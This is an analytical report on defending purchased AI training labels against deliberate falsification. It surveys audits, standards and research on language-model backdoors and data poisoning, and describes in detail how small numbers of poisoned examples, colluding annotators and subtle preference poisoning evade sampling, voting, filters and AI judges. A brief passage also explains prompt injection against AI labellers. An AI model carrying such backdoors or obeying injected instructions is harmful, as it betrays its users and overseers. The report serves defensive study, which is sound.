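After the March attack, LiteLLM's chief technology officer said the company would switch to Vanta and choose its own independent auditor. LiteLLM later announced the result in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. On October 21, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. According to LiteLLM (2026), its own release process "built, signed and published" a version containing malware that stole credentials.

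This weakens the idea that LiteLLM's troubles were all due to a bad audit, because by October the company had new controls, a new compliance platform, an auditor of its own choosing and strong reason to take security seriously. The new report could still be accurate, and we can't tell from a single case how often audited companies are breached.

After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff proposed digital signatures so that users could verify that a release came from LiteLLM. In October, LiteLLM's own system signed the malicious version. A user who checked the signature would have correctly confirmed that the file came from LiteLLM and still installed malware. This is especially relevant to labels because the checksum on the false password rating has the same limitation.

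### The accountants' response

The accounting profession was worried about hasty SOC 2 work before DeepDelver's post. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported that dozens of companies sell software for SOC audits and that some promise compliance within weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and can't sign an opinion, so they send clients to accountants, often at small firms. Some of their marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year.

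The software can improve an audit by letting the auditor collect evidence straight from the client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. The danger comes from pressure to finish quickly and cheaply, which may lead an auditor to accept the staff's word that a control works without inspecting anything. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from some firms would be "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Most of the accountants quoted in the article work for established firms that are losing business to cheaper ones, so they have an interest in criticising those competitors. Their concern is still plausible, and the AICPA acted on it within months.

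In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* described how deals with software companies could compromise an auditor's independence. For example, a software company might supply 80% of an auditor's clients, sell the audit and software as one package, set the auditor's share of the price, promise every client a "clean audit" and require the report within three weeks. An auditor who finds serious failures at one client may then fear losing most of the firm's income. Under the AICPA's code of conduct, auditors must set their own fees and cannot take clients won through another company's misleading promises. If no safeguard can remove a serious threat to their independence, they must turn down the work.

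*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in May, describes more practical guidance. Accounting firms undergo peer review, in which outside accountants check the quality of their work. The AICPA warned that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a copied audit may look sound until someone compares it with another. If a firm seems to finish audits unreasonably fast, or shows other warning signs, reviewers may select about five audits led by different partners. They then compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

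Comparing the risks and tests listed in different reports is a better way to detect copying than counting shared sentences. A payroll company and a labelling company may both receive an opinion in the standard wording, but they shouldn't have the same risks or need the same tests in the same numbers. If their reports match on these points, the auditor probably didn't think about either company. An audit firm that fails the review may have to change how it manages quality or have outsiders examine its completed work.

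Since June, AICPA staff have planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and help them choose which audits to examine. The AICPA also has experts recheck some of the peer reviewers' conclusions. This should make blatant copying riskier. It is too early to know how many firms these checks will catch, and a buyer who already holds a SOC 2 report can't wait for the auditor's next review.

However, a buyer can use the same method to compare the tests in two data vendors' reports if the vendors used the same auditor. The February article also suggests looking at the audit firm's size and peer review results, and asking whether the controls reflect the risks of the industry. For a labelling company, that last question can show that a report is careless or that it doesn't cover labelling. If every control would suit a payroll company equally well, the auditor has probably not looked at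 labelling.

Better auditing alone would do little to help label buyers if most genuine SOC 2 reports leave labels out. As a made-up example, suppose 100 data vendors have SOC 2 reports. Ten of the reports are worthless because the auditor tested nothing, and 15 of the other 90 include a proper test of label checks. If peer review removed all ten worthless reports, the share with useful information about labels would rise only from 15% to 17%.

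### Whether certified companies are safer

Certification could still be a useful sign if careful companies were more likely to seek it. A vendor that manages passwords well might also manage annotators well, even if no auditor looked at the annotators. But if certification is easy to obtain, it may attract the wrong companies, a problem economists call adverse selection, because it is most useful to companies that customers would otherwise distrust.

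The economist Benjamin Edelman found this pattern among websites, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. For a large list of sites, Edelman compared privacy certification by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as harmful downloads and spam. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which was stricter about whom it certified, were slightly safer than average.

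The study doesn't show that a TRUSTe seal made any site worse, and SOC 2 audits are much more demanding than the old website seals. Vendors also have a different motive for getting a SOC 2 report, because large customers now expect one from nearly every supplier. Since good and bad vendors alike have to get one, adverse selection is weaker, but having a report hardly distinguishes one vendor from another.

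Adverse selection could still affect the choice of auditor. Vendors with weak controls have more reason than those with strong controls to avoid demanding auditors and look for one who promises a quick pass. BBBOnline's better results suggest that strict checking can keep poor applicants out. A buyer may therefore learn more from who signed a SOC 2 report and how long the work took than from whether the vendor has one.

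## How few false labels matter, and what label checks catch

The risk to a buyer from a few false labels depends on how much they can harm a model and how likely ordinary checks are to find them. Researchers have mostly measured the harm by planting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests of the model therefore rarely reveal them.

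Much of the best-known evidence concerns pretraining documents rather than labels. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of documents, mostly from the public web, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations and preference comparisons. Data vendors mainly supply material for fine-tuning. Results about web pages may not apply to preference ratings, because someone writing a web page can include any text, while an annotator who compares two answers can usually change only which one is marked as better.

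### Whole documents

The most quoted figure, 250 documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase.

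The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

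Anthropic cautioned in its summary of the study that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. It was unclear whether such small numbers would be enough for larger models, or for behaviours like writing insecure code. The experiments also did not show whether a backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that follows pretraining.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a user's computer. The largest model, with four billion parameters, had 32 attempts at each test request. It issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests when the trigger looked ordinary, and for 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of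 symbols.

The poison in that experiment was about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much as in the 250 documents. The attack still sometimes succeeded when the researchers cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. A backdoor can therefore survive clean fine-tuning, but the amount of poison an attacker needs varies a lot with the behaviour and the trigger.

### Demonstrations

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to what vendors sell. They trained models on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests that contained a trigger, along with examples of normal behaviour. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. As in pretraining, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

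That number can be higher than 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model 161 times, with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, to make it take a hidden harmful action in response to a trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the model took the action in at least 90% of the cases containing the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data.

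Much smaller numbers can be enough for a narrower aim. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned demonstrations to 1,000 clean ones to make a model work a chosen word, such as the name of a country, into one kind of writing, such as poems. The attack needed no trigger beyond the task itself. It succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all versions, but for 11 of the 12 models, the version that worked best succeeded more than 70% of the time. The chosen words appeared in less than 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks moved by about one percentage point. A buyer who tested the finished model on those benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect anything. Ten examples might not be enough in a set of 100,000, though.

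Adding clean data can even strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the clean lists let the model learn that the behavior depends on the name.

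A buyer might test a suspicious delivery by training a small model on it alone. That test could reveal no backdoor, yet the delivery could still plant one once the buyer combines it with clean data from other vendors. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, as Clarke and colleagues also found.

### Preference labels

In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor by corrupting the comparisons that a reward model learns from. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites two results from 2024. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor, and in the other, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. That would be 500 and 300 comparisons in a set of 100,000.

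Random corruption does far less damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs from a public dataset, then trained reward models on it. With 10% of the labels swapped, the models' accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at 16% swapped labels in the smaller model and 33% in the larger.

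Careless annotators do so little harm that accuracy is a poor way to detect false labels, though the limited harm is good for buyers. Wu found that the effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels that were the closest calls, the smaller reward model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when the swapped labels were the clearest cases. A reviewer would also have the most trouble proving that a label was false when it was a close call.

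*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical study of an annotator who can change labels but not the answers themselves. It derives upper and lower bounds on how many labels such a person must flip to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour, and shows that careful selection can considerably reduce the number. The paper assumes the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which an ordinary annotator can't do, though an administrator or an intruder at the vendor might be able to.

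This evidence does not establish how many false labels a buyer can safely accept. The experiments used fairly small models, and the attackers usually knew more about the data than a real annotator would. Still, it is reasonable to worry about a few hundred false labels, and the examples below assume 250 in a delivery of 100,000. The finding about 250 documents does not establish that number for preference labels.

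### What a random review finds

The simplest check is to have an expert review a random sample of labels. If *p* is the share of labels that are false, each draw has a 1 − *p* chance of not being false, so the chance that a sample of *n* labels contains no false ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of a large set.

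With 250 false labels in 100,000, *p* is 0.0025. If the reviewer checks 1,000 labels, the chance of drawing none of the false ones is 0.9975 to the power of 1,000, or about 8%.

The 8% chance of missing them all applies only if the reviewer recognises every false label in the sample. Some false labels are hard to recognise, especially in code or medicine, or where the two answers are close. If the reviewer recognises only one in five, the chance of finding one on any draw falls to 0.0005, and the chance of finding none in 1,000 draws rises to about 61%. The reviewer would then have to check about 6,000 labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

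Even when a reviewer recognises that a false label is wrong, it looks like an honest mistake. If annotators make honest errors on 5% of labels, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 errors, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count from 43 to 57 would be ordinary. The sample will also contain two or three false labels on average. A reviewer who marked all of these wrong would count 52 or 53 errors, which would not prompt an investigation.

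A bigger sample is of limited help. A 10% review, like the one in the SOC 2 example, would cover 10,000 labels, about 25 of them false. It would also include about 500 honest errors, a number that would typically vary by about 22 from sample to sample.

For many preference datasets, 5% is too optimistic. Wu notes that the researchers who built the dataset in the experiment agreed with their own annotators only 63% of the time. If a reviewer disagreed with 37% of honest labels, a sample of 1,000 would produce about 370 disagreements, give or take 15, and two or three more would be impossible to notice.

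Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that if a fixed number of poisoned items is enough at any scale, sampling and manual inspection become less likely to find them as the dataset grows. By the formula above, if 250 labels in a million are false, a reviewer who checks 1,000 has a 78% chance of drawing none of them.

### Gold questions and agreement scores

Gold questions, which have known answers, measure individual annotators instead of the whole delivery. They are very good at catching people who don't try. An annotator who picks between two answers at random will get about half of them wrong, and a vendor will notice after a dozen or two gold questions.

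An annotator who lies selectively is much less likely to be caught. Suppose a vendor gives each annotator 100 gold questions and investigates anyone who gets fewer than 85 right. An honest annotator with a 5% error rate gets about 95 right. One who makes the same honest mistakes but also lies on 1% of all tasks, without knowing which are gold, gets about 94 right.

An annotator who lies about only one subject may not lose even that point. If the 250 false labels are the delivery's only labels on password storage, that subject accounts for one task in 400. If the 100 gold questions cover subjects in the same proportion as the ordinary work, the chance that any of them concerns password storage is only 22%. The annotator may also recognise a gold question. On preference tasks, gold questions need an obvious winner, which makes them look different from most of the work, and annotators who work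 together can tell each other which questions keep coming up.

Agreement scores have a different weakness, which is that collusion can raise them. They measure how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance. If two annotators agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Now suppose the two secretly arrange to give the same false answer on 1% of the comparisons. They now agree on all of those, so their overall agreement rises to 80.2% and the score rises to 0.604, even though they have added false labels.

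High agreement is good evidence of quality only if the annotators reached their answers separately. A shared chatbot, a misleading guideline or a faulty tool can make them agree on something false. According to Wu, correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

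Asking annotators to explain their choices can fail to catch a faulty or compromised labelling tool. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then justify their choices. On 200 occasions, the justification page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some wrote reasons that fitted the wrong answer. The swap was harder to spot because they couldn't see both answers, but a labelling tool with the same design could record a false preference and collect a sincere explanation for it.

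### Weighing annotators by their record

Vendors can do better than counting every vote equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining several people's judgements when nobody knows the right answers. The Dawid-Skene model starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It compares each annotator's labels with these answers to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to people with better records, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

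Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A, and two others who are each right 70% of the time prefer B. A majority vote would choose B. Under Dawid-Skene, the first annotator's vote counts as odds of 9 to 1 for A. The other two votes each count as odds of 7 to 3 for B, or about 5.4 to 1 when multiplied. If both answers were equally likely before the votes, A has a 62% chance of being correct.

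Multiplying the odds is valid only if the annotators' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, so that one annotator's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. If one of the two people who chose B had copied the other, the second vote would add no information, and A's probability should be 79%.

Colluders break this assumption on purpose. For example, two annotators might answer honestly on everything except password storage, where they both choose the insecure code. Password storage is such a small part of their work that the model still estimates each one's accuracy at 94%. An honest colleague, whose estimated accuracy is 95%, chooses the secure code. The model then assigns a probability of about 93% to the insecure code being better, and counts the honest colleague's answer as a mistake.

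More elaborate versions can estimate accuracy separately for each subject or look for pairs of annotators who make the same mistakes. These would help, but they need enough labels on each subject and some items where the answer is known or honest annotators are in the majority. If everyone who labels password storage is part of the scheme, it cannot be detected from the votes alone.

### How many colluders can win a vote

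The risk from colluders under a simple majority vote is easy to calculate. Assume three annotators, drawn at random from a large pool, label each item. Assume also that a share *c* of the pool colludes and always gives the same false answer, and that everyone else is always right. The false answer wins if at least two of the three are colluders.

The chance of exactly two is 3*c*²(1 − *c*), because the honest annotator could be any of the three. The chance of three is *c*³. Adding these gives 3*c*² − 2*c*³.

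| Share of annotators who collude | Share of items where the false answer wins | False results in 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 30 |
| 5% | 0.7% | 725 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2,800 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 21,600 |

Voting is a strong defence when colluders are rare. If 10% of annotators collude and each item has one annotator, they could make 10% of the labels false. Voting cuts this to 2.8%, but in a set of 100,000 labels that is still 2,800 false labels, more than ten times the 250 in the earlier example.

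Colluders who lied about everything would also be easy to find. When 10% of the pool colludes, two honest colleagues outvote each colluder on 81% of items. Almost any count of how often each labeler disagrees with the others would expose this. To avoid detection, colluders would have to lie rarely, for example on a single subject.

Honest annotators' votes usually leave evidence of collusion too. If 10% of annotators collude, one honest annotator is outvoted in about 27 of every 28 false results. A buyer who receives individual votes can look for pairs of annotators who repeatedly outvote different colleagues on the same subject.

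The formula underestimates how many false labels survive voting when vendors don't assign work at random. If one subcontractor supplies all three annotators for a tenth of the items, and all three collude, voting removes none of the false labels in that tenth. Specialist work has a similar problem because the pool is small. If only ten annotators are qualified to judge security code and three of them collude, they will hold a majority in 22 of the 120 possible groups of three, or 18%.

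### Falsification on one subject

If all 250 labels on password storage are false and 5% of the other labels contain honest errors, accuracy across the whole delivery is 94.8% instead of 95%, while accuracy on password storage is zero.

A vendor could instead take a small sample from every subject. Suppose the 100,000 labels cover 400 subjects with 250 labels each, and reviewers check 20 labels on each subject, or 8,000 in total. They find errors in 5% of honest labels but still recognise only one in five of the false ones. On average, they would find one error in a subject with honest labels and four in password storage.

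If the vendor investigated every subject with four or more errors, it would have a 59% chance of investigating password storage, and it would also investigate about six subjects with no false labels. Seven or so investigations are manageable. If the same 8,000 reviews had been spread at random over the delivery, they would have included about 20 false labels among 400 honest errors. Reviewers who are better at recognising false labels would improve the odds.

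Choosing the subjects is the hard part. If a vendor sorts its work only into "coding", "medicine" and "creative writing", password storage is grouped with thousands of other coding tasks, and the attack would be hidden again. An attacker might also target something that cuts across the vendor's categories, such as every answer that mentions a particular company. The buyer should help choose the subjects, because it knows better than the vendor what the model will do and where a false label would be most dangerous.

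### Filtering the data automatically

Software can check every label instead of a sample, but it can still fail to recognise a bad one. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write short answers to ordinary requests while secretly favouring something, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still picked up the preference, even when they came from a different company than the first model.

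The researchers then tried 11 defences on the data. Some looked for unusual words, some had another model judge each answer, and one rewrote every answer in new words. The word filters and the judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate as for clean ones, even in tests where the judge received a full description of the attack and its target.

None of the defences consistently stopped the attack. When the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in half of its answers to questions about its favourites. The figure was 56% after the fully informed judge filtered the data and 44% after rewriting. The most effective defence was a classifier that the researchers had trained on examples of the actual poison, which stopped one of the four preferences they tested it on.

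In the main experiments every answer was poisoned, which makes this attack quite different from a dishonest annotator entering a few false ratings. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. The closest real case would be a compromised AI labeller that writes all of a vendor's demonstrations. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

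The same word filter and judge both found every poisoned example in cruder attacks that used a conspicuous trigger word. Filtering is worth doing because it forces attackers to be subtle. But when a vendor reports a clean filter result, the attacks it has ruled out are mostly ones that a person would have recognised on sight.

Checking the finished model is a useful second defence, but an unreliable one. In *Phantom Transfer*, asking models directly about their preferences raised suspicion every time for the simple version of the attack, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence agency's research programme, describes methods that could detect backdoors in many smaller models. For large language models,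 the researchers consider traditional detection computationally infeasible, and nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

### Results in the defenders' favour

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned data first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. For labels, this advantage depends on keeping every individual vote, so that the buyer can run new tests on last year's data.

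Developers can also use training methods that tolerate false labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to preference labels that seem unreliable. The researchers randomly flipped between 10% and 30% of nearly 20,000 labels and compared the resulting models with one trained normally on clean labels. Models trained normally on the flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons at a flip rate of 10% and 34.5% at 30%. With the reweighting method, the win rate stayed between 53% and 55%. The method handled random errors well, but this result is weaker evidence about deliberate falsification, because colluders who consistently give the same false answer on one subject may look reliable.

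*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a defence against deliberate attackers. It calculates in advance how much flipping each comparison's label would change training, then removes the comparisons with the greatest potential effect or reduces their weight, without identifying which labels are false. A buyer who feared 250 false labels in 100,000 would remove the 250 most influential comparisons. The attacker might still have flipped 250 of the remaining labels, but each could do only limited damage.

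Yang and colleagues proved a limit on how much any such attack can change the model. The proof applies to a simplified kind of model, and their experiments on more realistic ones are preliminary. The buyer also has to guess the maximum number of false labels, and it loses some honest labels that could have been very useful for training. Even so, this kind of guarantee suits a buyer who can't tell which annotators are lying.

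### What an assessment has to measure

A vendor's accuracy rate, agreement score and gold-question results mostly measure carelessness. They are worth having, but a vendor could have excellent figures on all three and still miss 250 false labels about password storage. An assessment of label integrity needs to measure how well the vendor detects falsification that is rare, deliberate and concentrated on one subject, including when several annotators work together.

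The most informative figure would be the share of deliberately planted false labels that the vendor's checks find. A buyer should also ask how many honest annotators the same checks wrongly flag, since a vendor could catch every dishonest annotator by flagging everyone. Speed also matters, because several of the attacks above failed below a minimum number of poisoned examples. A vendor that reliably stops a dishonest annotator after 30 false labels may therefore prevent the damage.

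## What AI-specific standards add

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and most questionnaires leave it to the vendor to identify false labels as a risk. Several newer AI standards and laws explicitly mention data poisoning or training data, so a company that follows them can't easily overlook the subject. Their value to a buyer of labels depends on whether they apply to the data vendor or only to the buyer, and on whether an independent party checks the labels themselves or only the documentation.

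### Poisoning as a control of its own

The AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of security controls for AI, has the most direct requirement. Its control DSP-21 requires a company to have measures "to prevent data poisoning in AI models and continuously detect such". Neither the current SOC 2 criteria nor ISO 27001 addresses poisoning as explicitly, and the AICPA's points of focus on it are still a draft.

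The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists ten things for auditors to verify for DSP-21. They include whether the company validates its data sources, removes corrupted or suspicious data before training, monitors datasets for unusual patterns, encrypts them and restricts who can change them. The company should also train its staff to recognise poisoning and have a plan for responding to it.

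A buyer could pass all ten checks and still train on the 250 false labels about password storage. It might validate the source by collecting the vendor's SOC 2 report, and monitor the data with software that looks for duplicates and odd words. Restricting who can change the data wouldn't exclude the annotators, and encryption would protect their false labels along with the correct ones. The training check covers employees, but the annotators may be freelancers working for another company.

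The response plan is probably the most useful of the ten, because working through it can show a buyer what data it lacks before an incident happens. To investigate a poisoned delivery, the buyer would want to find everything else the same annotator labelled, and it can't do this if the vendor delivers only one combined label per item.

Some neighbouring controls also apply to labels. DSP-23 requires version control for datasets and restrictions on unauthorised changes, which protects integrity in the narrow sense. Under DSP-20, auditors look for a record of every transformation and a data dictionary that describes the labels. DSP-24 is the closest to covering the labelling itself. Under its guidelines, auditors check for a documented labelling process and for procedures to measure the data's accuracy, although most of its other guidelines concern bias and relevance. The matrix also uses the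 word "labeling" in DSP-04, where it means tagging documents by sensitivity.

AIS-05, on security testing, requires more than documents. Under the guidelines, auditors should ensure that adversarial testing takes place and that the company deals with the findings. The guidelines list poisoning, evasion, extraction and misuse as examples. A buyer could meet this requirement by planting false labels in a copy of its data to see if its checks find them. It could also hire a firm to attack the finished model with hostile prompts, and an auditor might well accept that.

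HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying security in health care, has an AI security certification that covers similar topics. They include data poisoning, compromised training datasets from third parties, and "dataset sanitization", or cleaning data before use. Including third-party datasets is useful because that is how a vendor's labels reach a buyer. Sanitization has limits, though, since the word filters and AI judges in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments missed most of the poisoned answers.

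### Which company has to comply

The Cloud Security Alliance writes separate guidelines for each role in the AI industry. A model provider develops, trains and distributes models. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) describes an application provider as one that builds products for end users on top of those models. A company that sells 100,000 preference ratings does neither, so the duty to detect poisoning falls most naturally on the buyer. A vendor with its own labelling model would count as a model provider, but perhaps only for the data that trained that model.

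The buyer's duties can still affect the vendor. Auditors of model providers are supposed to review contracts with outside data providers and confirm that audits such as SOC 2 cover data pipelines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* also tells auditors to confirm that customers do not rely solely on their providers' audits. That advice is for companies that use AI services, but it would be just as sensible for companies that buy labels.

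A company can advertise its use of the matrix through the Alliance's STAR for AI programme. When it launched in October 2025, the programme had two levels. At level 1, a company answers the AI-CAIQ questionnaire about itself and publishes the answers. At level 2, it also needs a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and the Alliance's software scores its answers. The outside auditor at level 2 audits the company against ISO/IEC 42001, so a listing doesn't prove that an auditor has gone through the ten checks for DSP-21.

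ISO/IEC 42001 fits data vendors better because it recognises data provider as a role an organisation can have. It works much like ISO 27001, with a scope the company sets and an outside audit. The data controls require the company to document how it acquires data, set requirements for data quality, record where data came from, and define how it prepares data. The accompanying guidance mentions labelling as a form of preparation and data poisoning as a threat to AI systems. Another control covers whether suppliers' services fit the company's approach to responsible AI, and a vendor could apply this control to its labelling subcontractors.

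Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical vendors from the ISO 27001 example, could probably both get this certificate too. Alder might require that blind second labels disagree with the first on no more than 5% of items, while Birch might require that 99% of records have every field filled in. Both could prove that they met their own definition of data quality. An auditor could criticise Birch's requirement as too weak for a company that sells labels, but the standard gives no figure to support that criticism.

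### Measuring the labels

A separate series, ISO/IEC 5259, covers data quality for machine learning. Part 2 provides measures of data quality, Part 3 sets requirements for managing it, and Part 4 describes the process, with guidance on labelling training data and organising the people who label it. This guidance is closer to a data vendor's business than anything in ISO 27001, and a buyer could cite it in a contract instead of inventing its own vocabulary.

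A typical accuracy measure is the number of correct items divided by the number examined. The series lets companies choose which measures to use, which data to apply them to and what result is acceptable. A vendor with false labels on password storage could therefore comply with the series and report only the accuracy of the whole delivery, which those labels barely change.

If a preference question has no correct answer, the vendor could at best measure how consistently people answer it. To find deliberate falsification, a buyer would still need someone to check who made the errors and on which subjects.

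### The AICPA's partnership on AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) for AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from such systems. The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that a full launch is expected in early 2027.

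The data rules in AIUC-1, which label buyers may hear described as "SOC 2 plus AI", mostly protect people whose data might end up in a model without their permission. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped to develop AIUC-1, says the standard's data section deals with customer data policies, access controls, leaks and "unauthorized training". CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also mentions policies on how customers' data is used for model training. A buyer of labels has a different worry, that the data it has permission to train on is false.

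The security section is more relevant, because it includes adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text hijack the model reading it. A vendor's AI labeller reads thousands of answers, and one of them could contain a hidden instruction to prefer that answer. If the vendor used a certified agent for this work, the buyer would have some evidence that the agent resists such instructions. Because it would come from testing the agent's behaviour, it would be stronger evidence than a policy document. But an agent could resist every injected instruction and still prefer insecure code because someone had poisoned its training data. The certification also wouldn't apply to a vendor that employs only human annotators.

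According to KPMG, AIUC provides certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Selling insurance could give it a reason to want accurate tests, since failures by certified agents may lead to claims. But it also benefits if many companies get certified. Neither incentive does much to address false training labels that nobody notices.

### Government guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities, including control over labels. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. A dishonest annotator comparing two answers has almost the reverse ability, since they can change the label but not the answers. These terms would help a buyer describe the threat precisely in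 a contract or risk register. However, the taxonomy doesn't require anyone to do anything, and it contains nothing for an auditor to certify.

NIST is also adapting its general security guidance to AI. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems. A related project, announced in August 2025, is producing "overlays" that tailor NIST's main catalogue of security controls to different uses of AI. Both are voluntary for private companies, but the overlays may have more force than the profile because US federal agencies have to follow the catalogue. The catalogue's main integrity control is meant to detect unauthorised changes to software and information, so the overlays would have to add a lot to address a label that was false from the start.

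In May 2025 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends tracking where data came from, using checksums to detect changes, and having trusted people digitally sign each revision. It also covers poisoning, but much of that discussion concerns datasets collected from the web. For example, an attacker might buy an expired web address that a dataset still lists and put new material there. Checksums work well against this because the new material doesn't match what the dataset's creator saw, but they can't detect an annotator's false rating, because it was already false when first recorded.

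The agencies also suggest that buyers consider requiring dataset providers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material. This would put a duty directly on the data vendor, which few of these texts do. But because the certificate would cover only known material, a vendor that has never looked for false labels could sign it in good faith. The certificate would be more useful to buyers if it also described how the vendor had checked.

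The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning among the reasons AI needs its own security code. The code is voluntary, but the government intended it as the basis for a standard from the European standards body ETSI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only text here that makes the handling of annotation a legal duty. It applies stricter rules to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of these systems to have suitable data governance practices that cover "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The data must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's own summary omits "to the best extent possible", although no large set of human labels could be free of errors.

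Humans in the Loop's *EU AI Act Training Data*, a guide from a labelling company, interprets the article as a duty to document annotation and calls it the requirement that most teams underestimate. The company has an interest in the subject, but it is probably right that many providers will start with documentation. The article also requires appropriate practices, which a provider with perfect records of bad labelling would not have.

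Article 10 does require one examination that could expose false labels, because providers must look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Suppose a provider buys labels on whether job applicants are qualified, and a group of annotators deliberately marks down women. Comparing the labels for men and women could reveal this. If the annotators instead favoured anyone with a certificate from one training company, the same comparison would not reveal it. The article also lets providers meet some of the quality requirements across a combination of datasets, so a provider might try to offset one bad delivery with better data.

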